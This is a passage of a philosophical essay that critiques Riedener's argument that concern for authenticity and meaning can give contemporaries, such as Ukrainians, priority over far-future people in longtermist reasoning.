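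He also denies that the concern has to be selfish. Kaya, a rising politician in Eritrea, is committed to improving the country's schools and is good at it. She thinks she could do slightly more good by going into consulting and donating to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms, but consulting appals her and she has no connection to China. If she stays in politics out of concern for her fellow Eritreans, she isn't acting for her own sake. Riedener thinks her choice may well be admirable, at least if the difference in good done isn't too vast.

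Longtermists think the difference is usually vast. Suppose one contemporary counts as much as 100,000 far-future people. The quadrillion people whom the standard argument expects us to affect would then count as much as 10 billion contemporaries, still more than 200 times the population of Ukraine. A sufficiently large future would outweigh any such discount.

Riedener replies that a fixed discount doesn't capture what seemed wrong with the standard argument. That argument would be no more convincing if the future contained a decillion people (10³³) instead of a septillion. He concludes that contemporaries must sometimes have lexical priority, so that no number of far-future people could outweigh them. He doesn't think this is true of every decision, and he wants to balance the two groups' claims over a whole life. Most people never do anything specifically for the far future, and they could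 do quite a lot without making their lives inauthentic or meaningless. But if Kaya let longtermism decide her job, spending, votes and even whether to tell minor lies, with everything else only a tie-breaker, she would be alienated from nearly everything she can appreciate or directly affect. He thinks this isn't the life she has most reason to live, however many people are at stake.

One might respond that Kaya's life would hardly change, because we know so little about the long-term effects of most actions that near-term benefits would usually decide what she should do. Riedener points out that she could always try to earn more money and donate it to AI safety. Even if she lived as before, she would have to see her ordinary concerns as almost absurdly trivial, which would itself be alienating.

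This explains why Kaya needn't devote her whole life to the far future, but it doesn't establish lexical priority. Riedener accepts that if we could rather directly save quadrillions of contemporaries, this would outweigh almost any competing concern, presumably including authenticity and meaning. So if authenticity and meaning only compete with our reasons to help far-future people, saving a quadrillion of those people should outweigh them too. His argument requires that inauthenticity and distance weaken our reasons to help those people, and that no increase in numbers can make up for it. He says that inauthenticity can weaken our reasons, but he doesn't explain why it should do so to this extent.

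His work with Lovett makes the problem harder. To measure someone's welfare, Lovett and Riedener multiply the value of each thing the person is in contact with by how intimate the contact is, then add up the results, subtracting contact with bad things. If meaning worked like this, enough value could compensate for very slight contact. Helping Ukraine would add more meaning than helping far-future people only if our contact with each Ukrainian's good were over 23 million times as intimate, given the expected numbers in the standard argument and equal benefits per person. Riedener could reject this formula for meaning, since it is an account of welfare, but he would need a replacement.

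Riedener's practical conclusion is more modest than lexical priority may suggest. He thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now, but that in many situations we ought to act for our contemporaries' sakes, even if that does somewhat less expected good. In his view, the United States should invest more in AI safety, but it should also prioritise helping Ukraine, simply for the Ukrainians' sakes. When he drafted the chapter, American aid to Ukraine had reached $68 billion, while recent estimates put annual global spending on reducing existential risks from AI at $10 million to $50 million. Even a tenfold increase in the higher figure would have cost less than 1 per cent of the aid. The United States could easily have afforded both, though this doesn't settle how it should have spent its next billion.

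### If the future is less strange

The assumption of unknown differences might also be false. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that our descendants, if they survive, will live largely as we do. The expected 10¹⁵ people then include 100 billion whose lives we could appreciate. Riedener observes that longtermists would have to change their emphasis to argue this way, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. He also thinks it very unlikely that our way of life will last for hundreds of thousands of years, because we have so many problems and so much technology for addressing them. On his figures, however, the chance would have to be below about one in 23 million for the expected number of people like us to be smaller than the number of Ukrainians, and it is hard to be that confident about the distant future. His appeal to meaning is a better reply, because even familiar lives in the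 far future would depend almost entirely on forces outside our present actions.

Longtermists can also reject the objective list theory. If welfare consists in pleasure or in the satisfaction of desires, they can care about future people's welfare without knowing what those people will enjoy or want. Riedener accepts this about hedonism, and adds that we might then also derive a little more meaning from helping future people. To answer these critics, he needs an independent defence of his theory of welfare, which the chapter doesn't attempt.

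Another objection, for which Riedener thanks Jacob Barrett, is that few things seem more meaningful than safeguarding humanity's future. Riedener partly agrees, and replies that he has argued only against appeals to the number of future people. He allows that it may be valuable in itself for our species to fulfil its potential, and that we may be able to appreciate this value and express ourselves in it. But he doubts that it could dominate all nearer-term concerns, since the far future seemed so important only because of the number of people in it. That doesn't follow, because a value can take precedence without depending on numbers, as humanity's special value does on his own reading of Aquinas.

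Other philosophers disagree about what such collective values imply. Jonathan Knutzen argues that further cultural developments would make humanity's history more collectively meaningful, and that premature extinction would be bad because it would prevent them. Masny replies in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if collective meaning is analogous to individual meaning, it gives us substantially different reasons to prevent extinction from those Knutzen discusses. The manifestation account suggests one way to develop the analogy. Humanity's achievements over a million years could manifest the character of humanity as a whole, even though a single donor contributes almost nothing to them.

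Some critics share Riedener's worry about alienation but would drop both of his assumptions. They blame temporal neutrality itself, the principle that a benefit matters equally whenever it occurs. In their view, it requires us to judge from no particular point of view, and so cuts us off from the relationships and experiences that make moral reasons compelling to us. This objection doesn't depend on any prediction about the future. But it counts equally against impartial concern for strangers today, so it can't explain why Americans should put Ukrainians ahead of far-future people. Temporal neutrality also allows you to favour your family over strangers, as long as you give strangers equal weight whenever they live.

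Riedener's opening example raises a further difficulty because the United States, unlike Leah, Djamila and Kaya, is not a person. *Longtermism, authenticity, and where the burden should fall*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that individuals should pursue longtermism only in ways that fit a good life, while governments, universities and foundations should bear the heaviest responsibilities because they can act impartially without becoming alienated. Riedener could answer that governments act through officials and citizens, who have lives of their own. But a citizen whose taxes pay for AI safety can still devote herself to her friends, her work and the schools in her town, so the state could spend a great deal on the far future before anyone's life became inauthentic or meaningless. Riedener suggests that countries like the United States and Ukraine might be friends of some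 kind, but he has already conceded that friendship can't justify a large enough discount.
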